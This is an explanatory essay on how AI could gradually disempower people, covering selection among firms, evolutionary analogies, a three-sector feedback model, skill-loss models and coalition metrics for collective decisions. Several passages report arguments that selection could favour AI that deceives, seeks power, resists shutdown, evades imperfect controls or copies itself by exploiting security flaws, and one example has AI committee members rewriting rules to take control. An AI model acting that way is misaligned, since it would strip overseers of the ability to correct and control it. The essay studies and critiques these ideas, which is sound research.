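Suppose that firms making up 90% of the economy delegate 10% of their decisions and grow by 5% a year, while the rest delegate 60% and grow by 10%. Average delegation is 15%. With only two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares and their differences in delegation and growth, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00225. Dividing this by the average growth factor of 1.055 gives the first-year rise in average delegation, 0.21 percentage points. After ten years, the heavy delegators make up 15% of the economy instead of 10%,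 and average delegation has risen to only about 17.5%. It would take about 47 years for the heavy delegators to make up half of the economy.

A wider gap in growth would not change this result much. If the light delegators shrank by 5% a year, average delegation would still be only about 26% after ten years. Selection alone could never raise the average above 60%, the highest level at the start, because a higher level can spread only after some firm tries it.

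Small changes in policy have larger effects:

| What happens each year | Average delegation after ten years |
|---|---|
| Firms only grow at different rates | 17.5% |
| Every firm also delegates one percentage point more | 27.5% |
| 5% of the light delegators also copy the heavy ones | 37% |

If an economy handed over most of its decisions to machines within a decade or two, most of that change would therefore have to come from imitation and direct adoption. Managers can decide against copying a rival, so this kind of change leaves more room for choice. But they may copy because they fear losing customers, in which case competition drives the change long before any firm fails.

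How much of the change counts as selection also depends on whether a researcher counts firms or delegation practices. If the researcher counted practices, each copy of a practice would be a kind of birth, and rapid imitation would count as rapid selection.

The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that delegation causes growth. Firms that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster for other reasons, such as good management.

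### Would selection favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies Lewontin's conditions to the AI systems themselves. He observes that AI systems differ, that developers base new versions on old ones, and that businesses copy whatever works best. Suppose one company forbids its AI agent to break the law, while another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first, and more companies will copy it. Meanwhile, managers stop checking what their agents do because they have seen no serious error for months or years.

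Hendrycks expects that the most widespread AI systems will eventually deceive people, seek power and protect themselves from shutdown. He calls such systems selfish and compares them to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. A gene for sparing those cubs would soon die out, because lions without it would have more offspring. He adds that AI could evolve much faster than animals, since many generations of software might pass in a few minutes.

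His definition of selfishness covers any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that takes somebody's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also classes AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Part of the conclusion follows almost automatically from this definition, because customers buy AI that can do people's work, and doing people's work counts as selfish. The claim that selection favours deception and resistance to control needs separate evidence.

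The Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble one another, as Hendrycks correctly replies to the objection that copying software is not biological reproduction. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse earlier designs and data.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows from them. Developers redesign systems deliberately, often in large steps, and borrow improvements from rivals. Above all, they choose which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Selection has made many dog breeds meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Such selection does not guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have also produced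 fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

The argument about deliberate choice is stronger than the one about borrowing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. Borrowing can thus speed up dangerous changes as well as useful ones, and among firms it would make delegation spread faster.

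An intelligent AI system might also realise what developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to do this, so the argument is circular. They do not rule out that deception could arise without natural selection.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026, think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeding has made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect controls would also favour the systems best able to evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. An AI would not need high intelligence to manipulate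 people, since even the rabies virus can manipulate its host.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test, however, because they can only choose moves. An AI agent with access to computers and bank accounts has far more ways to evade control.

Experimental evidence indicates that selfishness can evolve in software when nobody selects against it. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray in which digital organisms copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Shorter programs that copied themselves faster came to dominate. Then parasites appeared that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of those parasites. Ray had not expected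 this variety.

In current AI development, however, people still decide which systems to keep. Boudry gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Its human designers set the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce new versions.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also warn that developers, who can test only how a complex system behaves, may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The experiments show that AI can copy itself, but to evolve, the copies would also have to differ in lasting ways that affected their survival, over many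 generations and without human control.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape and reproduce unsupervised one day. He expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any of this. Firms might delegate most of their decisions to obedient AI because it does what they want. The better developers are at domesticating AI, the more attractive delegation becomes. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce results that none of the competitors intended.

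### Humans and AI as parts of one organism

Selection can also turn separate organisms into parts of a larger one. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Biologists call it an evolutionary transition in individuality when entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of a unit that reproduces as a whole. The evolution of animals from single-celled ancestors is another example.

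In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI might come to form a unit of this kind. They open their article by imagining an AI system embedded throughout society that learns from people and influences them (reproduced in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Competitive and economic pressures could help create it, and it would not need to copy itself. Rainey and Hochberg do not consider the outcome inevitable. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they think it depends on how societies govern AI.

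Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that a transition requires more than dependence, because the combination of humans and AI would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. A single AI system that everyone shared might affect which people had children, but it would not give rise to new combinations of humans and AI.

Families could meet the condition if each child received an AI system with algorithms copied from the parents' systems, as Rainey (2023) suggests in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Families with more helpful systems might then raise more children, who would inherit those systems. But this would be slow, because a human generation lasts decades, and it would require people to keep their family's system. Most people now use whichever model a company offers. If children get the same new model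 as their neighbours, they inherit no differences in AI systems for selection to act on.

The proposal is more relevant to delegation when Rainey applies it to businesses, which compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the biological sense. If a portable AI system contained a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could install a copy elsewhere and recruit new staff, creating a new company that resembled its parent. Competition could then favour the companies that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep employees who comply with the AI system's routines. Franchises already do something similar with manuals and inspections, so AI could strengthen an existing form of copying.

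He notes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus, which came from the other partner, now regulates them. Creating AI would not guarantee humans control of a combined organism. The comparison has limits because, unlike a mitochondrion, which cannot leave its cell, an employee can resign or join a union.

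The larger unit formed by humans and AI might not be an agent either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that such a unit could have some properties of an evolutionary individual but would need further organisation to be a cognitive one. People could then lose influence without any human or machine gaining it.

Biologists also disagree about whether humans have already been through a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal in which groups of people, together with their cultures, became higher-level units more than half a million years ago. The paper calls attempts to describe such units more speculative than other research on the subject.

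### Mutualism, parasitism and domestication

Biologists have several models of how one species comes to depend on another. In mutualism, both species do better together than apart. In parasitism, one species benefits at the other's expense. In domestication, one species controls the reproduction of another.

Delegation often resembles mutualism, a relationship in which both species benefit. A town gets better budgets from its software, and the supplier gets money to improve the product. The town can benefit in this way and still lose influence over its budget, so a more useful distinction is between facultative mutualists, which can live without their partners, and obligate mutualists, which cannot. The town's dependence on the software would be facultative if its council could still write the budget itself.

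An app that keeps people scrolling longer than they want to resembles a parasite. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, which makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without a plan, and software could likewise manipulate people without intending to. Boudry objects that the harm from a deliberately addictive product, such as cigarettes, comes from the company that wants to profit from it. If so, calling the app a parasite distracts from the people who could change it.

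At present, people domesticate AI, because they decide which systems to copy and which to discard. Livestock help explain the fear that the roles could switch. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle are extremely successful in evolutionary terms, but farmers decide which of them breed and when they die, so biological success is no evidence of agency. A company that kept only compliant employees would resemble a breeder in some ways, but it would not control whether those employees had children.

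### What researchers could test

Selection among firms is the easiest of these mechanisms to test. Researchers could follow a sample of firms for several years, record how much they delegate, how fast they grow and which close, and then use the Price equation to separate the effect of growth differences from that of firms changing their own policies. To test whether delegation causes growth, they would also need to compare firms with similar managers and markets. If heavy delegators grew no faster than similar firms, selection could not explain the spread of delegation, although imitation still might. The share of decisions a firm delegates would be hard to measure because decisions vary so much in importance, from approving an invoice to closing a factory.

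They could also test Rainey's idea about businesses. If it is right, new branches that use a copy of the parent company's AI system should resemble the parent more than branches that use only manuals, and the resemblance should help them spread.

The risk of uncontrolled AI evolution is harder to measure. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a reproducible test for when a system can evolve enough to justify controlling its replication. In a controlled experiment, researchers could count how many generations of copies survive without human help and check whether differences between copies persist and affect their survival.

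The comparisons with mitochondria, parasites and livestock are only analogies. They can suggest what to measure, such as whether a town could still manage without its software, but they do not show how fast people will come to depend on AI or how likely that dependence is to become permanent.

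## Complex systems: feedback between sectors and points of no return

Whether people could recover the influence they lose to AI may depend on how the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Complex systems researchers study such interactions. They call behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions between a system's parts and, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explains, cannot be deduced from the parts separately. For example, a traffic jam can form even when every driver is trying to keep moving.

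Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these three sectors could make a loss of influence worse, which they call mutual reinforcement. They are replying to the objection that the sectors would keep one another in check. On that view, if firms stop needing workers, voters can make the state tax the firms, and if the state neglects its voters, journalists can expose it.

### How losses in one sector reach another

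They reply in part that influence between sectors is "agnostic to human values". A state that can regulate companies can also seize its citizens' property. A company can pay for a newspaper's investigations, or buy the newspaper to stop them. If companies needed people less, those that benefited could use their wealth to influence politics and the media. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies investing heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

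These examples show that the links can spread harm, but not how often they do. Feedback can also dampen a disturbance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that an assessor has to establish the feedback's direction and strength in the system being assessed.

Attempts to repair one sector can also shift the burden to another. For example, state payments funded by taxes on AI companies could replace lost wages but would make people depend on the government. This would give the government a new way to pressure them, such as threatening to stop payments to anyone who protests. People would rely on the state to protect their economic interests while AI also weakened their influence over the state.

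Kulveit and colleagues give two other examples of the same problem. A state that regulated AI-made media to protect its citizens would gain power over what they read. If citizens had more direct power over the state, whoever shaped their opinions would also gain influence over it.

The leverage the government gains depends on the form of the payments. Officials can easily stop a discretionary benefit but would find it harder to take away dividends from shares that people own. The argument is therefore a reason to design redistribution carefully, but it does not show that people would be better off without it, since those with neither wages nor payments could quickly become absolutely disempowered.

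The sectors also share incentives. Firms, ministries and households all adopt AI because it is useful to them, so people could lose influence in all three sectors at once even if no sector affected the others. Limits on corporate lobbying might stop losses from spreading, but they would not remove this common cause. Because the losses share a cause, an assessor cannot treat them as independent events when estimating their probability.

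AI may link sectors more closely and make them more likely to fail from a common cause. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that join previously separate domains. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns of a monoculture, in which so many institutions rely on the same model that one fault affects them all.

### A model with three sectors

A small model shows how sectors that are stable separately can be unstable together. Let E, S and C be the influence people have lost in the economy, the state and culture, measured in points from 0 (no loss) to 100 (total loss). In each period, a fraction p of a sector's loss persists, and a fraction s of it spreads to each of the other two sectors. The economy's loss in the next period is then

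E(next) = p × E + s × (S + C)

and the other two sectors follow the same rule. Each point of loss leaves p points in its own sector and adds s points to each of the others, so the total loss changes by a growth factor of p + 2s every period. If the factor is below 1, losses fade, and if it is above 1, they grow.

| Loss that persists (p) | Spread to each other sector (s) | Growth factor | Total loss after ten periods, starting from 10 points |
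|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 1.10 | 25.9 |
| 55% | 20% | 0.95 | 6.0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the first three rows, each sector would recover equally well on its own, and only the strength of the links between sectors differs. At 20%, the links are strong enough to turn recovery into decline. In the last row, people resist, for example through strikes or lawsuits, and regain enough influence each period for losses to fade again.

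Watching a single sector could be misleading. Suppose the initial loss of 10 points is all in the economy, with 70% persistence and 20% spread. After three periods the economy's loss has fallen to 5.3 points, which looks like a recovery. But the state and culture have each lost about 4 points, so the total loss has risen to 13.3. The economy's loss stays below 10 points until the twelfth period.

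The timing of resistance matters too. If people took ten periods to organise, the total loss would already have reached 25.9 points, and it would take about another 19 periods to return to 10. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) simulates a system in which stabilising influences are weak and act late, and the system becomes unstable almost at once. The destabilising influences are also stronger in that simulation, so it does not show the effect of delay alone.

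The model so far covers a single setback, but shared incentives would cause new losses all the time. If AI adoption took another 2 points from every sector in each period, losses would settle at 6.7 points per sector with no spread, and at 20 points with a spread of 10%. A mathematically stable system can therefore still leave people with much less influence than before.

The result also depends on how an assessor divides up society. Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to law and research. With five sectors, 70% persistence and 10% spread along every link, the growth factor would be 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.1, and losses would grow. But counting law separately from the state doesn't change society itself, so the assessor would have to re-estimate the spread for the new sectors.

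The model also assumes that every link spreads losses. If people who lost their jobs organised and gained political influence, the spread from the economy to the state would be negative. Jedlička finds this kind of balancing feedback missing from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

In this model, the size of a setback doesn't affect whether it fades, but it would if large losses made recovery harder. Suppose the spread is 20% and persistence is 55% while each sector has lost less than 30 points. Above 30 points, persistence rises to 70% because people no longer have the money, skills or organisations to resist. A setback of 25 points in every sector then shrinks by 5% a period, while one of 35 points grows by 10%.

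Researchers first used the idea of a tipping point to describe abrupt social changes, according to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025). The review quotes a formal definition from climate science, in which a tipping point is a critical value of some condition, such as temperature, beyond which a tiny disturbance causes a large change in the system within a given time. In the three-sector model, the spread between sectors could be that condition.

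Reversing the cause may not reverse the effect, which scientists call hysteresis. In the example, small losses fade if the spread is below 22.5% and grow if it is higher, because the growth factor then passes 1. Suppose the spread rises to 25% and stays there until losses pass 30 points. Bringing it back to 20% would not stop the losses from growing, because persistence is now 70% and the growth factor is 1.1. The spread would have to fall below 15% for losses to shrink. Between 15% and 22.5%, people may recover or go on losing influence, depending on how much they have already lost.

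Something similar could happen in the imaginary town if it replaced its treasurer with cheaper software and nobody trained treasurers any more. Even if the software later cost as much as her salary, the town would still depend on it.

A system can become fragile long before it tips. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026) gives growing inequality as an example of a slow change that makes a society less able to withstand a shock such as a trade war. But tipping takes time, and *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) notes that a system can sometimes pass a threshold without tipping. In the example, people could still recover if the spread fell back before their losses reached 30 points.

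Tipping can also spread from one system to another. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a chain of ecosystems can tip one after another if each is already close to its threshold, and some systems can cause a neighbour to tip without tipping themselves. By analogy, changes in culture could carry a disturbance from the economy to the state while culture itself seemed healthy. An assessor who found a sector stable would therefore still have to check whether it was passing disturbances to other sectors.

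### Early-warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the model, with 55% persistence and a spread of 10%, half of a small loss disappears in about two and a half periods. With a spread of 20%, this takes more than 13 periods. Slower recovery also makes fluctuations larger, because the effects of separate shocks accumulate. If random shocks of the same size hit all three sectors in every period, the variance of the losses, a measure of how widely they fluctuate, would be about four and a half times as large at 20% as at 10%.

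Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, suggest looking for warning signals in the skills of people who depend on AI. They cite work by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues showing that such signals often precede abrupt changes in complex systems.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) provides experimental support from ecology. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. They detected warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But they knew which change to expect, took frequent measurements and had a similar lake for comparison. Researchers studying AI's effects on society have no similar society with unchanging AI adoption to use as a comparison.

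False alarms are a serious problem, partly because fluctuations also grow when shocks get bigger, even if the system is no closer to tipping. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that studying only systems that have already collapsed makes the signals look more reliable than they are. In their simulations, systems that had changed state purely by chance often showed apparent warnings.

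An alarm is less likely to be correct when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose 5 towns in 100 are close to a tipping point, and a test detects 4 of them but also raises an alarm in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 alarms would be correct.

Some changes may come without warning. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) distinguishes three causes of tipping: conditions slowly pass a critical value, a random shock pushes the system over, or conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Slower recovery is mainly a sign of the first. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no warnings before abrupt climate changes recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010) that random fluctuations had probably caused the changes.

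AI could also hide the signals. If software made the town's services more regular, the figures would fluctuate less from year to year, even as the council forgot how to manage without the software.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. Its central idea is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions slowly weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

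She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

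An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario shows how a blackout could do far more damage in a society that had already lost trust and savings. It depends on many steps going wrong and gives no probability for any of them. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic is also evidence that a connected world can recover, and international links helped researchers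 develop vaccines quickly. She does not explain why survivors of the wars could never rebuild.

Jedlička criticizes her for modeling only reinforcing feedback. This is slightly unfair, because her diagram of accumulating harm includes local recoveries, and she describes a threshold beyond which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. But she says little about what could strengthen balancing feedback, such as the social conflicts Jedlička expects.

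Her hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment. In her scenario, people lose agency because institutions stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that may work very well without people. Power cuts and market crashes would therefore be poor indicators of the loss they describe. The two dangers could still be connected, since people with little influence over their institutions would find it harder to repair them in a crisis.

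In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that models of AI risk should include more causal mechanisms. Several researchers have begun to model one such mechanism, the loss of skills through delegation.

### Recent models of delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who practises a skill on some tasks and delegates the rest. Practice improves the skill, and delegation lets it decay. If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill settles at one level, wherever it started. But if she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, she practises less, her results get worse, and the AI's advantage grows. The model then has two stable outcomes: she has full skill and delegates nothing, or she has no skill and delegates everything.

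Skill in the model runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill is 0.5 in the paper's standard settings. With these settings, a person with the same skill who delegates more than a third of her tasks eventually loses the skill, while one who delegates less eventually stops using AI. A more capable AI makes the loss more likely. A person with a skill of 0.8 can safely delegate a third of her tasks when the AI's skill is 0.5, but only about 11% when it is also 0.8. Her results may improve at first in either case, so good early results do not show that she will keep her skill.

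Huang and Vishnoi do not claim that the model is calibrated to real people. Its worst outcome is extreme partly because the main version assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's work. When they allow such learning, people keep some skill, but the model still has two outcomes. The model covers individuals, whereas a society can keep a skill as long as some people practise it.

Park and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole populations and add social pressure to delegate. They simulate 100 people, with human and AI capability each on a scale from 0 to 1. Human capability stays above 0.8 while AI capability is below 0.8, but drops to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubles that last figure, but only to 0.31.

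Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but internet use is very different from delegating work to AI, and schools changed in many other ways between 2003 and 2022. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay, but not the existence of a threshold.

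*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates that institutions could reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. These estimates deserve little weight. In the central equation, an institution's capacity can never rise, so the model assumes the permanence it is meant to demonstrate. The paper's check against the US budget also treats $150 billion of preventive spending in 2007 as about 86% of all federal spending, but the total was more than $2.5 trillion.

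### Data for calibrating the models

To estimate how much a loss of influence persists and spreads between sectors, researchers would need repeated, comparable measurements of people's influence in each sector. They would also need to tell whether a loss in one sector led to a loss in another or both had a common cause. They could compare towns where automation closed the largest employer with similar towns that used the same AI tools but kept their largest employer. If residents of the first group then lost more political influence, the loss had probably spread from the economy. The time they took to regain it would help show how much of a loss persists.

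Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI is involved in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power can turn into political power. They also recommend studying similar feedback in past technological transitions. That study would have to include societies that recovered, or it would repeat the mistake Boettiger and Hastings identified.

To measure people's skills, Huang and Vishnoi propose giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because people may otherwise keep the tasks they do best for themselves and appear more skilled than they are. A council could similarly draft the budget of one randomly chosen department without AI each year. Huang and Vishnoi also describe findings that would count against their model, such as early reliance on AI making no difference to people's later skill after accounting for their initial skill.

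Even good yearly data might not show whether losses were fading or growing. If the true growth factor were 0.95, a standard statistical approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.11 after 30 yearly readings, so the estimate could easily fall on either side of 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 150 readings. Researchers could reach that margin sooner by combining data from many towns, but towns that share a national government and buy the same software would not provide fully independent evidence.

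## Measuring who can decide: a model from social choice theory

Models of feedback between sectors need a measure of how much influence people have. For collective decisions, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting the groups that can settle a choice in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They point out that existing evaluations of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not what happens to human decision-making when an institution adopts AI.

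They study collective agency. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy group, paraphrases their definition as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. Such a measure would not capture an individual's loss of agency, such as when a woman can no longer plan her own career without a chatbot.

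### Decisive coalitions

Social choice theory is the study of how groups combine their members' preferences into a collective decision. Any set of members is a coalition. A coalition is decisive between two options if the group chooses the one that everyone in the coalition prefers, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

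A coalition can be decisive on some matters but not others. For example, a town's roads committee may choose which street to repair but have no say over the tax rate. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the same ideas to combining beliefs instead of votes, defines a dictator as the only member of a decisive coalition.

For a vote between two options, a list of winning coalitions can describe the whole voting rule. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, 2026) cites a 1983 result by Hervé Moulin that such a list can describe any rule that treats both options alike and never rewards a dishonest vote. Votes among three or more options are more complicated.

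Suppose the imaginary town has a budget committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three of them can pass a proposal, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The five groups of four and the full committee are also decisive, but they are not minimal because each could lose a member and still win.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, which here means how many members are people and how many are AI systems. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency, and the committee example can illustrate each.

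### Removing people and adding AI

In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the town abolishes two of the five seats because software now does those members' work, any two of the remaining three people can pass a proposal. The committee then has three minimal coalitions of two people each. Their composition is still entirely human, but there are fewer of them and they are smaller.

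These numbers do not show whether people in general have lost influence. If everyone else votes at random, the chance that one member's vote settles the result rises from 37.5% to 50% when the committee shrinks from five to three. The remaining members have gained influence that the other two lost. The metrics would also change in the same way if the town had abolished the seats to save money, without using AI.

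In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. The table shows what happens if the town keeps five seats but gives some to AI systems.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they agree on. With three AI members, the two remaining people can pass nothing without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can pass proposals without them. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help to detect an accelerating loss of agency. In this example, however, the decline in the number of all-human coalitions slows just as people are about to lose their majority, falling by six, then three, then one as each AI system replaces a person.

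The count also depends on the size of the group. If two of a legislature's 101 members were AI systems, people would hold 98% of the seats, but only about 24% of the minimal coalitions would be all human, not far from the 10% in a committee of five with two AI members. But if the two systems always voted together and everyone else voted at random, the systems would decide 75% of the votes in the committee and only about 16% in the legislature. An assessor who compared the two bodies by their all-human coalitions would miss most of this difference.

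### When AI writes the shortlist

In AI agenda control, AI influences which options people get to consider. Suppose all five committee members are human again, but software reads the residents' requests and picks the projects that go to a vote. The ten minimal coalitions stay the same, but the members can choose only from those projects. In an interview published by RAND, Boudreaux said this kind of influence would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

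The software could determine the outcome even without hiding anything. Suppose the town can afford a library, a road or a swimming pool. Two members rank the library first, the road second and the pool third. Two rank the road first, the pool second and the library third. The last member ranks the pool first, the library second and the road third. If they vote on two options at a time, the library beats the road by 3 to 2, the road beats the pool by 4 to 1, and the pool beats the library by 3 to 2.

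If the committee votes on two projects and then compares the winner with the third, whichever project is considered last will win. Software that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the project, provided the members vote honestly. Changing the voting rule may only replace this problem with another. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes social choice theorems showing that no method of combining preferences can meet several desirable criteria at once.

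Coalition metrics can detect control over the shortlist if the assessor treats shortlisting as part of the decision. If nothing can reach a vote without the software's approval, three members can no longer fund a project it leaves out. Each minimal coalition then consists of the software and three people, so its size rises from three to four and none is all human. If members can add projects themselves, the ten human coalitions are still formally decisive, and the assessor has to find out whether members ever hear about the projects the software left out. Moon and Boudreaux recommend benchmarks for AI's effect on the available alternatives as well as for the number of people in decisive coalitions.

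AI can also give people more options. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, organisations achieve better results when AI offers them a set of choices instead of a single best solution. In one example, a retailer's system found promising employees in unexpected parts of the company. The magazine produced the article with TCS, an IT company that sells AI services, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The town could check its own software by having a few residents make a shortlist from the same requests and comparing it with the software's.

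### The terminal state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which there is a single minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Any other decisive coalition must then include all the members of this one. Each of these members can veto any proposal, and nobody outside the minimal coalition can help pass or stop one.

They associate this state with irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far away it is. One reason to expect it to last is that "every choice" includes the choice of who may vote, so nobody outside the coalition could change the rules without its consent. Boudreaux similarly warns that AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand power back. Moon and Boudreaux also refer to theories that people may eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim their role. An assessor cannot tell whether that has happened by counting coalitions,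 and so needs separate evidence of a tipping point.

The distance to the terminal state is hard to judge. When the committee has three AI members, nine of its ten minimal coalitions still include a person. But if the committee can change its own rules by majority vote, the three AI systems could reach the terminal state in a single meeting by making their own agreement necessary and sufficient for all later decisions.

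A group can also have a single minimal coalition without including any AI. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict has only one, which consists of all the jurors. A human dictator is a minimal coalition of one, yet dictators have often lost power to people who had no formal vote. The terminal state is therefore permanent only if nobody outside the coalition can overrule or overthrow it. A national parliament could abolish the town's committee, for example, so a permanent loss would require similar changes in parliaments, courts and armies.

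### Votes and real influence

The overthrow of dictators also shows that people can have a lot of influence outside the formal rules. Residents who might move away, or clerks who might strike, can change a budget without sitting on any committee. An assessor who counted only votes would not notice if people lost this implicit influence.

Influence within a committee can also differ from the number of votes. Suppose all five members are human, but two of them always vote as the same AI system advises. The system then needs only one more vote to pass a proposal. In practice, there are four minimal coalitions. Three consist of the system and one of the other members, and the fourth consists of those other three members. Only the fourth is free of AI, although by the official count all ten minimal coalitions are entirely human. If a third member stops reading the drafts and approves whatever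 the system proposes, the system can decide everything alone.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a real case of officials adopting a chatbot's answers. In 2025, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of National Endowment for the Humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE accepted the answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. One grant was flagged because a whaling museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience.

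The government argued in court that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The court replied that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and in May 2026 it found the cuts unconstitutional. Legally, the decision belonged to people. It is less clear whether the staff had lost agency, because accepting every answer may have given them the result they wanted. One of them testified in defence of cancelling a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. To judge the chatbot's influence, an assessor would need to know whether the staff would have rejected an answer they disliked.

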